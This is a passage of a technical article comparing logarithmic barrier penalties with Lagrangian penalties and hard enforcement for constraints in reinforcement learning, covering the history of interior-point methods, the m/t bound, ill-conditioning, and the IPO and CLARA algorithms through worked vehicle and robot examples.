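# Logarithmic barrier penalties for constraints in reinforcement learning, compared with Lagrangian penalties and hard constraints

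## What is a constraint in reinforcement learning, and what makes it soft or hard?

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Many tasks also have limits. For example, a robot arm must not press too hard on a part, and an electric car must reach a charger before its battery runs out. One way to include such a limit in the learner's objective is to add a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that is mild while the learner is well inside the limit and grows without bound as the learner approaches it.

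Logarithmic barrier penalties come from constrained optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best choice within given limits. The alternatives are simpler fixed penalties, Lagrangian methods, which adjust the penalty's weight during training, and hard enforcement, which removes the forbidden choices. A fair comparison must separate two questions that papers often conflate: what quantity the limit applies to, and what happens when exceeding it would earn the learner more reward.

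### Reward, cost and the constrained problem

At each time step k the learner observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward rₖ. Its policy, written π, is the rule it acts by: for every state, a probability for each available action. In most current work a neural network computes those probabilities, and learning means changing the network's parameters. The usual goal is the largest expected discounted return,

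J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over the randomness in the policy and the environment. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

A constraint needs a second signal. Alongside the reward, each step produces a cost cₖ, such as energy used or force applied, and the costs add up in the same way:

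C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

The designer then sets a limit d, the largest value this cost may take. The result is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP):

maximise J(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

With several costs, each has its own limit, and the policies that satisfy every limit make up the feasible region. The slack, z = d − C(π), is the distance left before a limit. It is positive when the constraint holds and negative when the policy breaks it. *IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019), which introduced a log-barrier method for this problem, also allows a second form of cost, the average per step. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) converts a per-step limit into a limit on the discounted total by dividing by 1 − γ, so at γ = 0.99 a limit of 0.01 becomes 1.

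Kim and colleagues, who trained six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, give a practical reason to keep a cost separate instead of subtracting it from the reward. A reward for walking often has ten or more terms, and the weight on each has no meaning outside the sum, so engineers find the weights by repeated trial. A limit on joint torque has physical units, and software can read it from the robot's description file. With more than ten constraints, Kim and colleagues needed only three reward terms.

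Most of what follows uses a much smaller example. A vehicle chooses a speed x, earns reward x, and must keep x at most 1. Speed is both the reward and the cost, the limit is d = 1, and the slack is z = 1 − x.

### An average, a probability, or every step

"Keep x at most 1" is clear when the vehicle holds a single speed, but when the speed varies, it could limit either the average speed or the speed at each step. Suppose a fair coin toss at each step sets the speed to 0 or 2. The average speed is then 1, which meets an average limit of 1, but the vehicle breaks a per-step limit of 1 half the time.

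*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven ways to write a safety constraint. Most of the confusion comes from three requirements, and the example of the coin-tossing vehicle shows how they differ. The table follows the vehicle for ten steps without discounting, and δ is the largest acceptable chance of a bad event.

| Requirement | Formula | The coin-tossing vehicle |
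|---|---|---|
| Limit on expected total cost | E[c₀ + … + c₉] ≤ 10 | Satisfied exactly: the mean total is 10 |
| Limit on the probability of a bad event | P(cₖ > 1 at some step) ≤ δ | Some step exceeds 1 in 99.9% of runs |
| Limit at every step | cₖ ≤ 1 for every k, with certainty | Broken at half of all steps |

Even the total can go higher than the top row suggests. It exceeds 10 in about 38% of runs, because the coin lands on 2 six or more times.

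A CMDP constrains only the expected total cost. It is popular because, as Wachi and colleagues point out, the total cost has the same mathematical form as the return, so a learner can handle it with the tools it already has for reward. But a policy can satisfy this constraint and still incur large costs in some episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well under a budget of 25, yet one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

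They then measured trained policies on simulated navigation tasks, with 100 test episodes per training run. On one task, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm designed to keep expected cost under a limit, had a mean cost of 19 against a limit of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. CPO also made little progress on the task, with a return of 2.9. Three other algorithms reached returns of about 25, but their mean costs of 47 to 52 exceeded the limit. The samples are small, with one to four training runs per result, but the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes exceeded the limit in all nine combinations of algorithm and task that they report.

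Meeting one of these requirements sometimes guarantees another. A per-step limit implies an average limit of the same size, since costs that never exceed 1 cannot average more than 1. A limit on expected cost can also imply a limit on probability. If the cost is 1 at every unsafe step and 0 otherwise, the undiscounted total cost of an episode is its number of unsafe steps. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of them, so keeping the expected number at or below 0.01 guarantees that the probability of an episode including an unsafe step is at most 1%.

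A policy can meet a limit on the probability of failure but exceed the same limit on the expected number of unsafe steps, which is why *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as different problems. For example, a policy that fails in 1% of episodes, and spends 50 steps in the unsafe region each time, meets a 1% limit on the probability of failure. But its expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 0.5, fifty times the substitute constraint's limit of 0.01.

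Kim and colleagues use the same 0-or-1 cost to bound how often a bad event happens per step, which is a much weaker guarantee than bounding the probability that it happens at all during an episode. If violations were independent and occurred on 1% of steps, only about one 1,000-step episode in 23,000 would have none.

Some constraints limit a total. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car, whose energy use over a trip must stay below what the battery holds. A high draw on one hill is harmless. The limit has to hold on every trip, because a car that arrives with charge to spare on half its trips and runs out on the other half may look fine on average. Wachi and colleagues show that this requirement is equivalent to a changing per-step limit, under which no step may cost more than what remains of the budget after earlier costs are subtracted (discounting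 adds a rescaling at each step). *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea while the policy is running, using the remaining budget to set a threshold for each action.

### Soft and hard describe the enforcement

A soft constraint is a requirement that enters the objective as a penalty. The learner can still take any action, and it will break the limit if the extra reward outweighs the penalty. A hard constraint restricts what the learner may choose or do, even if that lowers its reward. For the vehicle, a soft constraint reduces the reward whenever x is above 1, while a hard constraint is a speed governor that keeps x from going above 1.

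This is close to how Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw the line. With soft constraints, in their account, safety sits in the optimisation objective and the agent can explore every action. Methods with hard guarantees let through only actions that a separate check has verified as safe, and that check needs a model covering the relevant behaviour of the system. (Filters and shields of this kind are the usual machinery of hard enforcement.)

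Other papers use "soft" and "hard" for different distinctions. In *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a soft constraint limits the number of crashes per trajectory and a hard constraint rules out crashes altogether, so the two differ in the quantity bounded. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) classifies constraints by severity. Breaking a hard constraint means physical failure and ends the episode, while breaking a soft one leaves the aircraft in a recoverable condition. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) defines three levels of safety, from guaranteed through probabilistic to merely "encouraged", and puts the limit on expected total cost in the lowest level with ordinary penalties. That placement is defensible, since a limit on an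 average is a weak guarantee even when strictly enforced, but it makes it hard to tell whether a method is weak because of the quantity it bounds or because of how it enforces the bound.

The two choices are independent, and published methods include the less obvious combinations. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restricts the learner so that, with high probability, every policy it runs during training has an expected total cost within the limit. This is hard enforcement of an average, so individual trajectories may still exceed the limit. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) uses soft enforcement of a per-step constraint. Each violation reduces the future reward the learner can expect at the step where it happens, so good behaviour elsewhere in the episode cannot offset a hard impact, but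 nothing prevents the impact.

The labels "soft" and "hard" are most confusing when applied to Lagrangian methods. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) compared soft and hard versions of the problem of heating a simulated house in Brussels with as little energy as possible while keeping the temperature within comfort bounds. Their hard version for reinforcement learning is a CMDP with a limit of zero, which a Lagrangian method pursues by increasing the penalty weight on discomfort while violations continue. They note that this bounds an expected sum rather than every step. By the definition above, it is a soft constraint with a self-adjusting penalty weight, which was capped at 100 in their set-up.

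A strictly hard constraint would have made the problem unsolvable, because an episode could begin with the house already outside the bounds and the heat pump could not cool it. The experiment also suggests that the formulation can matter more than the algorithm. Moving from the largest ordinary penalty weight to the "hard" version changed energy use by 7 to 33%, while the three algorithms tested differed by at most 2% at that weight.

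### The perfect penalty, and why a learner cannot use it

On paper, a penalty can reproduce a constraint exactly. Define a function of the slack,

I(z) = 0 if z ≥ 0, and I(z) = −∞ if z < 0,

and maximise J(π) + I(z) with no constraint at all. Inside the limit the penalty changes nothing. Outside it, no amount of reward can compensate. As long as some policy satisfies the limit, the best policies are the same as in the constrained problem. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, begin their treatment of barriers with the same rewriting, with plus infinity in place of minus infinity because they minimise.

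The difficulty comes from how learners search. A policy-gradient method runs the current policy, estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected, and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to make the better actions more likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which makes several such passes over each batch of experience. Because large updates can ruin a policy, PPO uses clipping to remove the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, typically 20%. Clipping limits how far the policy moves in one update, but it does not take the policy's cost into account.

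The learner updates its policy by following the slope of the objective, and I(z) has no useful slope anywhere. It is flat inside the feasible region, so a policy just short of the limit gets the same signal from it as one far away. At x = 0.95, the slope of the vehicle's objective is 1, the same as at x = 0.2, and an update with step size 0.1 moves the vehicle to 1.05, where the objective is minus infinity. The objective is also minus infinity at 1.01 and at 5, so although the infinite penalty means that the learner must repair a violation before it pursues reward, as Liu and colleagues describe, it doesn't indicate which direction to move.

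Sampling makes the problem worse because the learner has to estimate C(π) from a batch of episodes. When a policy is close to the limit, a little noise can flip the penalty between zero and minus infinity. The log barrier replaces this jump with the curve (1/t) log z, where z is the slack. The curve has a slope wherever z is positive and falls to minus infinity as z approaches zero.

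## Where does the logarithmic barrier come from, and how does it work?

The log barrier is much older than its use in reinforcement learning. Economists and mathematicians developed it for problems where the objective and the constraints have known formulas, mostly gave up on it in the 1970s, and returned to it in the 1980s. The standard results about it, including how close its solution comes to the best constrained solution, apply to such problems, and some depend on conditions that a neural-network policy does not meet.

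### Frisch, Karmarkar and the years between

In the early 1950s the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch was working on linear programs, problems in which the objective and every constraint are linear in the variables. The standard tool was the simplex method, which George Dantzig had devised in 1947. It moves along the boundary of the feasible region from one corner to a better one, because the best value of a linear program normally occurs at a corner. Frisch's "logarithmic potential" method stayed inside the region by adding logarithms of the slacks to the objective. He described these logarithms as "a sort of radar" that keeps the search from hitting the boundary.

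Frisch's first working paper on the method, written in Norwegian, is dated 18 October 1953, according to Bjerkholt's *Ragnar Frisch and the origin of linear programming*. Most references, including the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Interior-point methods in mathematical programming*, date the idea to 1955. The English working paper that people usually cite is from 13 May of that year. According to Forsgren, Gill and Wright's *Interior Methods for Nonlinear Optimization* (2002), Frisch's version differed slightly from the modern one because he used the slope of the combined objective to choose a direction, but did not try to maximise the combination itself.

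Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick took that step in the 1960s. They solved the combined problem for one barrier weight, then reduced the weight and solved it again. They also proved under what conditions the solutions approach the constrained optimum. Their 1968 book, *Nonlinear Programming: Sequential Unconstrained Minimization Techniques*, seems to have introduced the term "interior-point methods".

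Barrier methods began to decline almost at once. Papers by Freerk Lootsma in 1969 and Walter Murray in 1971 showed that the barrier problem becomes ill-conditioned as the weight shrinks, meaning that its objective curves far more sharply in some directions than in others. This usually makes numerical work unreliable. Competing methods without this defect were appearing at the same time. Wright (2005) recalls in *The interior-point revolution in optimization* that by the early 1980s, nearly everyone in the field regarded barrier methods as a thing of the past.

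In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar announced an algorithm for linear programs that worked through the interior of the feasible region. Its running time grew only as a fixed power of the problem's size, whereas the simplex method can take exponentially long in the worst case, and he reported that it was 50 times faster than simplex. A year later other researchers showed that it was formally equivalent to the log barrier method. Frisch already had the barrier, but he did not have exact proofs, and Karmarkar's result was important because it guaranteed the running time. Bjerkholt therefore goes too far in concluding that Frisch had "the exact same idea" some 30 years before. Bjerkholt and Flåm (2014), in *Ragnar Frisch and interior-point methods*, call him a pioneer, which seems fair.

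Yurii Nesterov and Arkadi Nemirovskii extended the guarantee from linear programs to a much wider class of problems, in work that began in 1988 and led to a book in 1994. They identified the property of the logarithm that makes this possible and named it self-concordance.

### A sequence of easier problems

Let x stand for whatever the designer can choose, whether a single speed or all the parameters of a policy network. There are m constraints, with slacks zᵢ(x) = dᵢ − Cᵢ(x). The barrier method replaces the constrained problem with

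maximise B(x) = J(x) + (1/t) [ log z₁(x) + … + log zₘ(x) ]

where log is the natural logarithm. B exists only where every slack is positive, so the search has to start strictly inside the feasible region. The full method is a loop:

1. Pick a starting point with positive slacks and a modest t.
2. Maximise B for that t, starting from the current point.
3. Multiply t by some factor above 1 and return to step 2, until t is large enough for the accuracy required.

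*Log Barrier Method* (Toussaint, 2024) starts t at 1, doubles it each round, and stops once x barely changes. (Like most textbooks, it minimises and writes the weight 1/t as μ.) Starting with a very large t would make the barrier almost as abrupt as the infinite penalty and bring back most of that penalty's problems.

For the vehicle with J(x) = x and the limit x ≤ 1, the barrier objective is x + (1/t) log(1 − x). Its slope is 1 − 1/(t(1 − x)), which is zero when 1 − x = 1/t. The solution is therefore

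x = 1 − 1/t

so t = 10 gives a speed of 0.9 and t = 100 gives 0.99. The vehicle never reaches the limit, but it gets as close as the designer likes.

The solutions for all values of t form a curve called the central path. Its shape is clearer when the vehicle also has a lower limit, x ≥ 0, which adds (1/t) log x to the objective. When t is close to zero, the reward has little effect and the solution is close to 0.5, the speed that maximises log x + log(1 − x). As t grows, the solution moves towards 1, reaching 0.910 at t = 10 and 0.990 at t = 100.

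The path depends on both how the designer writes the constraints and which speeds those constraints allow. Listing x ≤ 1 twice leaves the feasible region unchanged but doubles its barrier term. If x has no lower limit, this moves the solution from 1 − 1/t to 1 − 2/t.

### The implied multiplier

At the top of B the slope is zero in every direction. The slope of log zᵢ is the slope of zᵢ divided by zᵢ, and zᵢ falls as Cᵢ rises, so the condition is

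∇J(x) = λ₁∇C₁(x) + … + λₘ∇Cₘ(x), with λᵢ = 1/(t zᵢ)

Here ∇ is the gradient, the slope with respect to each component of x. This condition defines a Lagrange multiplier, the weight on each unit of cost at which a little more reward no longer justifies the extra cost. In the barrier method, the slack determines this weight, so the method never sets it directly. The less slack a constraint has, the larger its weight.

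For the vehicle with one limit, the slack is 1/t, so the implied multiplier is 1/(t × 1/t) = 1 at every t. This is correct, because loosening the limit by 0.1 would increase the maximum reward by exactly 0.1. With the lower limit included, the multipliers at t = 10 are 1.11 for x ≤ 1 and 0.11 for x ≥ 0. The second should be zero, since allowing x below zero would not increase the maximum reward. The barrier gives even a constraint far from its limit some influence, which fades as t grows.

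For every constraint, the product of the multiplier and the slack is λᵢzᵢ = 1/t. In the exact solution of the constrained problem, this product is zero because either the slack or the multiplier is zero. Forsgren and colleagues call the barrier's version "perturbed complementarity". The logarithm is the only barrier, up to scaling and an added constant, for which the product doesn't depend on the slack. With the 1/z barrier that Charles Carroll proposed in 1961, for example, it does.

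### Why the loss is at most m/t

Let x̂ be the point that maximises B for some t, and let λᵢ = 1/(t zᵢ(x̂)) be its implied multipliers. Then no feasible point has a value of J greater than J(x̂) + m/t.

Hold the multipliers fixed and consider the function L(x) = J(x) + λ₁z₁(x) + … + λₘzₘ(x). Its slope at x̂ is zero, by the condition above. Suppose that J is concave, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never rises above the graph, and that each Cᵢ is convex, the same property upside down. Then each slack is concave, and so is L, because the multipliers are positive. A concave function has no separate peaks, so a point where its slope is zero is its maximum over all x. For any feasible x this gives

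J(x) ≤ L(x) ≤ L(x̂) = J(x̂) + m/t

The first inequality holds because the slacks of a feasible point are zero or positive, so the added terms cannot lower the total. The second uses convexity. The final equality adds m products, each equal to 1/t. Choosing the best feasible x completes the proof.

The barrier method requires strict feasibility, meaning that at least one point makes every slack positive. Without such a point, B is undefined everywhere and x̂ does not exist. A requirement that a cost equal an exact value leaves no such point, and Toussaint notes that equality constraints need separate treatment. Boyd and Vandenberghe make the same two assumptions and also assume that some point attains a finite optimal value. Vandenberghe (2013), in *Barrier method*, states the m/t bound for linear programs, multiplying the objective by t instead of dividing the barrier by t, which does not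 change the solution.

With one limit, the vehicle loses 1/t, which equals the bound. At t = 10, adding the lower limit doubles the bound to 0.2, but the actual loss is 0.09 because the second constraint has almost no effect on the solution. When only a few of many constraints matter, the bound m/t can be much larger than the actual loss.

A small loss of reward also doesn't always mean that x is close to the best point. Forsgren and colleagues give the example of minimising ½x² subject to x ≥ 0, where the solution, x = 0, lies on the limit but would be the same without it. The barrier solution is x = 1/√t. Its loss is only 1/(2t), which is within the bound, but bringing x ten times closer to zero requires a t one hundred times larger.

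Without convexity, the bound can fail. Another of their examples is a minimisation problem with two variables and two constraints, whose objective has two separate low points in the feasible region, one with a value of −1.125 and the other about −0.35. At t = 10 the barrier function also has two low points. A search that settles into the worse one stays there as t rises and ends about 0.77 short of the best value, even though m/t shrinks to zero. Forsgren and colleagues prove a weaker result that doesn't require convexity. Under mild conditions, and for large enough t, some sequence of barrier solutions approaches a local optimum of the constrained problem.

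The barrier can also fail when the feasible region is unbounded. The logarithm is positive once the slack exceeds 1 and keeps growing, so the barrier increasingly rewards distance from the limit. Forsgren and colleagues cite an example by Michael Powell that amounts to maximising 1/(x² + 1) subject to x ≥ 1. The solution is x = 1, but with the barrier added, the objective rises without limit as x grows because the logarithm outgrows the bounded reward.

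These caveats matter for reinforcement learning because expected return is generally not concave in a network's parameters. Liu and colleagues cite the m/t bound to support IPO, but the proof does not cover a neural-network policy at a local optimum.

### The cost of a sharper barrier

A larger t reduces the loss but makes B curve more sharply at its maximum. For the vehicle with one limit, the second derivative of B is −1/(t(1 − x)²), which equals −t at the solution, where 1 − x = 1/t.

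Gradient ascent repeatedly adds α times the slope to x, where α is the step size. Near the solution, the slope is about −t times the remaining error, so each update multiplies the error by about 1 − αt. The error shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires α < 2/t.

| Barrier sharpness t | Speed | Reward lost | Implied multiplier | Curvature | Step size must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
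| 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.002 |

Under the infinite penalty, a step size of 0.1 took the vehicle's speed from 0.95 to 1.05. With a log barrier at t = 10, the slope at 0.95 is −1, so the same step size lowers the speed to 0.85, and three more updates bring it to 0.8999. At t = 100, the slope at 0.95 is +0.8, so the same step size raises the speed to 1.03, where the logarithm is undefined. Even with a step size of 0.03, which is only slightly too large, the speed doesn't settle. Starting from 0.985, it goes to 0.995, then 0.965, then 0.986.

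With a single variable, a smaller step size solves the problem without really slowing progress, because the slope can be steep enough to make up for the shorter step. With several variables, a step size small enough for one can be too small for another. Suppose the vehicle also chooses a position y in its lane and loses ½y² for being off centre. The curvature in the y direction is 1 at every t, but both variables share the step size α, and each update multiplies the error in y by 1 − α. With α = 1/t, which is ideal for the speed, reducing the error in y to 1% of its starting value takes 44 updates at t = 10, 459 at t = 100 and about 4,600 at t = 1,000.

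This is the ill-conditioning that Lootsma and Murray described. The condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, is the usual measure of it and equals t in this example. Forsgren and colleagues show that, near a well-behaved solution, the condition number grows in proportion to t when at least one limit is active but fewer limits are active than there are variables. The barrier adds steep curvature in the directions that lead towards active limits and leaves the curvature in other directions almost unchanged.

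### How Newton's method copes

Newton's method uses curvature as well as slope. It fits a quadratic to B at the current point and jumps to the top of that quadratic, which amounts to dividing the slope in each direction by the curvature there. In the lane example it corrects y in a single step, whatever t is. For the speed, a little algebra shows that a Newton step changes the slack from z to

z(2 − tz)

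At the solution, tz = 1, and each step of this rule squares the error 1 − tz. An error of 0.5 becomes 0.25, then 0.06, then 0.004.

The same formula shows why t has to rise gradually. Squaring an error shrinks it only if the error is between −1 and 1, so Newton's method converges only from a slack between 0 and 2/t. If the vehicle starts at x = 0.5 and t is set to 100 immediately, the first Newton step sends it to x = 25. If the vehicle starts from the solution for a smaller t, its slack is 1 divided by that smaller t, and a modest increase in t keeps the slack inside the new range. Going from t = 10 to t = 15 leaves an error of 0.5 in size, and four steps reduce that to about 0.00002.

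Doubling t puts the first full Newton step exactly on the limit, and any larger increase puts it outside. Raising t from 10 to 100, for example, moves the speed from 0.9 to 1.8. Forsgren and colleagues find the same threshold, a factor of about 2, for general problems near the solution. In their example, an eightfold increase puts the Newton step far outside the feasible region.

The simplest remedy solvers use is to shorten any step that would leave the region, for instance to 99% of the distance to the boundary. Primal-dual methods, which had become the most popular kind by 2002, treat the multipliers as separate unknowns and apply Newton's method to the conditions for x and λ together. When t rises from 10 to 100 in the vehicle example, the old multiplier of 1 is still correct, and a primal-dual step takes the speed from 0.9 to exactly 0.99.

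The fear of ill-conditioning that led researchers to abandon early barrier methods turned out to be mostly misplaced. Newton's method solves a set of linear equations at every step, and when these are ill-conditioned, small rounding errors can normally cause large errors in the solution. In barrier problems, the rounding errors fall almost entirely in the steep directions, where dividing by a large curvature shrinks them. Forsgren and colleagues conclude that a careful implementation computes accurate steps as long as it avoids points extremely close to the boundary. In their view, the classical method's real flaw was the badly scaled step it took after each increase in t.

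Self-concordance explains why these good results do not depend on the details of the problem. Newton's method works well when the curvature changes little over the length of a step. The ordinary theory therefore assumes a fixed ceiling on how fast the curvature can change, and −log z has no such ceiling near z = 0. Nesterov and Nemirovskii instead used a ceiling that rises with the curvature itself. For a convex function g of one variable, the condition is

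|g‴| ≤ 2(g″)^(3/2)

With g = −log z, the second derivative is 1/z² and the third is −2/z³, so the two sides are equal. For linear programs, this kind of analysis gives a method whose number of Newton steps per extra digit of accuracy grows only with the square root of m, if t rises by a small factor each time. In practice, solvers raise t by a factor of 3 to 100, shorten the steps where necessary, and often finish in a few dozen Newton steps.

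### Why first-order learning copes less well

Most reinforcement learning uses first-order methods, which follow gradients and do not compute curvature. For a policy network with 100,000 parameters, the matrix of second derivatives would have ten billion entries, which the learner would have to estimate from noisy experience. Optimisers that adapt the step size for each parameter separately only partly help, because the steep direction usually involves many parameters at once.

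Raising t gradually also helps a first-order learner less. Each round starts from a good point, so the policy has less distance to cover. But in the vehicle example, the step size at the final t must still be below 2/t, so progress in the shallow directions is slow.

Checking a step is also harder for a learner. A solver with known formulas can compute the slack at a proposed point and shorten the step if the result is negative. A learner has to run a new policy to estimate its slack, which takes time in simulation and may cause damage on a real machine. When the slack is small, even a small error in the estimate can change the implied multiplier a lot, because the multiplier is inversely proportional to the slack. At t = 10, the vehicle's true slack is 0.1, and if the estimate is off by up to ±0.005, the multiplier is between 0.95 and 1.05 instead of 1. At t = 100, the true slack is 0.01,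 and the same error puts the multiplier anywhere from 0.67 to 2. An error of 0.01 can then make the estimated slack zero and the multiplier infinite.

To keep the multiplier equally accurate as t grows, the error in the slack must shrink in proportion to 1/t. The error of an average falls with the square root of the number of episodes, so a barrier ten times sharper needs about a hundred times as many episodes per update. For the vehicle, going from t = 10 to t = 100 would require that hundredfold increase but raise the speed only from 0.9 to 0.99.

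## What happens when the barrier is placed on a policy's expected total cost?

A return-level barrier applies the logarithm to the slack d − C(π), so it depends only on a policy's average total cost. The best-known example is IPO, which Liu and colleagues designed as a small addition to PPO. They keep t fixed throughout training, whereas the classical barrier method raises it in rounds.

### One IPO update

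Each iteration has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Average the total costs to estimate C. For each action, estimate its advantage (how much more reward followed it than the policy normally collects from that state) and its cost advantage (the same comparison for cost).
3. Form the objective L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + (1/t) log(d − C(θ)), where θ stands for the network's parameters and L_PPO is PPO's clipped objective. Each further constraint adds its own logarithm.
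4. Move θ a small distance along the gradient of L, then return to step 1 with the new policy.

Differentiating the logarithm gives the direction of the move:

∇L = ∇L_PPO − [1/(t z)] ∇C, where z = d − C

The factor 1/(t z) is the implied multiplier λ from the classical method, and IPO recalculates it from the slack in each batch. A Lagrangian method instead stores its multiplier between updates, raising it when the constraint is violated and lowering it when the constraint is satisfied with slack.

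For example, suppose a delivery robot's policy has two parameters, its speed and the clearance it leaves around people. A trip costs 1 if someone has to step out of the robot's way and 0 otherwise, and the limit is d = 0.5. Raising the speed parameter by one unit adds 1 to the expected reward and 1 to the expected cost. Raising the clearance parameter by one unit takes 0.2 off the reward and 0.5 off the cost. With t = 20 and a step size of 0.01, one update gives:

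| | Slack 0.25 | Slack 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on cost, 1/(20z) | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Slope for speed | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 |
| Slope for clearance | −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1 | −0.2 + 1.25 = 1.05 |
| Change in expected reward | +0.008 | −0.017 |
| Slack after the update | 0.24 | 0.04 |

When the policy's expected cost is far below the limit, the robot speeds up and passes slightly closer to people. When the cost is near the limit, the robot slows down and gives them more room. At slacks between 0.05 and 0.125, it speeds up but also leaves more room, because leaving room reduces cost with less loss of reward than slowing down does.

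OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, implements IPO without computing a logarithm at all. Its code calculates λ = κ/(d − C), where κ plays the part of 1/t, and replaces each action's advantage with

(advantage − λ × cost advantage) / (1 + λ)

An action with an advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 0.5 becomes more likely when λ is 0.2 and less likely when λ is 2.5. The gradient of a true log barrier grows without bound near the limit, but dividing by 1 + λ prevents this. The code also caps λ. It uses the cap when the policy breaks the limit, because the formula would then make λ negative and encourage higher cost.

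Before IPO, *A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization* (Zeng and Zhang, 2018) used a log barrier in place of PPO's clipping to limit how far an action's probability moves in one update. The method has no cost and no safety limit. It finished ahead of PPO on 34 of 49 Atari games, with three runs per game, but on only 27 when reward was averaged over the whole of training. The barrier bounds the squared difference between the square roots of the old and new probabilities at 0.5. An action's probability could rise from 0.1 to 1 without reaching this bound, so in these games the barrier probably worked more as a mild pull towards the old policy than as a strict limit.

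### Noise in the slack

Sampling noise can distort this weight greatly when the policy is near the limit. If the delivery robot makes 100 trips per batch and its true cost is 0.25, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.04. An error of that size changes the weight from 0.2 to 0.17 or 0.24. When the true cost is 0.48, the standard error is 0.05, more than twice the slack. A batch with 49 bad trips then gives a weight of 5, and one with 43 gives 0.7. In about 38% of batches, at least 50 trips are bad and the logarithm is undefined, although the policy is within its limit.

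These errors do not cancel over many batches. Estimates of 0.01 and 0.03 average to the true slack of 0.02, but their weights, 5 and 1.67, average 3.33 instead of the correct 2.5. Noise therefore tends to make the barrier push harder than it should, as long as the estimated slack stays positive.

Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, bound the number of episodes that is enough for an accurate barrier gradient. For a fixed t, it grows in proportion to 1/z⁴. An error e in the slack changes 1/z by about e/z², so e has to shrink as fast as z², and the number of episodes grows with the square of that. Going from a slack of 0.25 to 0.02 multiplies the bound by about 24,000. (Sharpening the barrier tenfold needs only a hundredfold increase because the weight 1/t then shrinks along with the slack.)

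### What the m/t theorem proves

Liu and colleagues support IPO with a version of the classical m/t theorem. Their proof assumes that a point where the gradient of L is zero maximizes the Lagrangian (the objective plus each slack times its multiplier) over all parameters. Without concavity, that point could be only a local maximum or a saddle point.

Even the global maximum of the barrier objective can lose more reward than the theorem's bound of 1/t. Suppose a robot must commit to one of two routes, with a cost limit of 1 and t = 5. The long route has reward 0 and cost 0.5, while the short one has reward 1 and cost 0.999. Both satisfy the limit, so the short route is optimal. But its slack is only 0.001, so its barrier objective is 1 + 0.2 log 0.001 = −0.38. The long route has a higher barrier objective, 0.2 log 0.5 = −0.14, so maximizing that objective selects the long route. The loss in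 reward is 1, five times the bound of 1/t = 0.2.

The theorem also concerns L_PPO instead of the return J. PPO builds L_PPO from one batch of data and clips it, so maximizing it under the constraints gives only the best next update. L_PPO also has different units from J because it measures an average advantage per step. The difference in return between two nearby policies is roughly that average divided by 1 − γ. With one constraint, t = 20 and γ = 0.99, a gap of 0.05 in L_PPO corresponds to about 5 units of return.

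Two years later, much the same group acknowledged part of this. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *CLARA*, a system that divides a mobile network's bandwidth among types of user, wrote that IPO had no theoretical guarantee of policy improvement. They offered one for a version built on Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor. The core of the proof is short. If an update does not lower the barrier objective, then with one constraint

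J(new) − J(old) ≥ −(1/t) log(z_new / z_old)

This limits how much worse the reward can get but does not guarantee that it will rise. At t = 20, an update that doubles the slack can reduce the return by up to 0.035. The result assumes that each update fully maximises its objective. The working version of *CLARA* reverts to PPO's clipped objective, which the proof does not cover. The paper repeats the m/t theorem with a similar proof.

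In practice, *CLARA* changes IPO by raising t during training. A large t made the policy fluctuate near the limit, so *CLARA* starts with a small t and multiplies it by a constant each time the policy converges, as the classical barrier method does. In a simulated base station sharing 100 megabits per second among video, voice and low-latency users, the original IPO with fixed t exceeded the limit on user dissatisfaction, while *CLARA* stayed within it.

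### Where the bound does hold

The bound fails in the two-route example because the robot has no option between the two routes. Suppose the robot instead tosses a weighted coin at the start and takes the short route with probability p. Its expected reward is p and its expected cost is 0.5 + 0.499p. Both are linear in p, so the barrier objective is now concave. Its maximum is at p = 0.80, where the loss of 0.198 is just inside the bound of 0.2.

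Occupancy measures extend this idea to every decision in a problem. As Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, define it, the occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends taking action a in state s:

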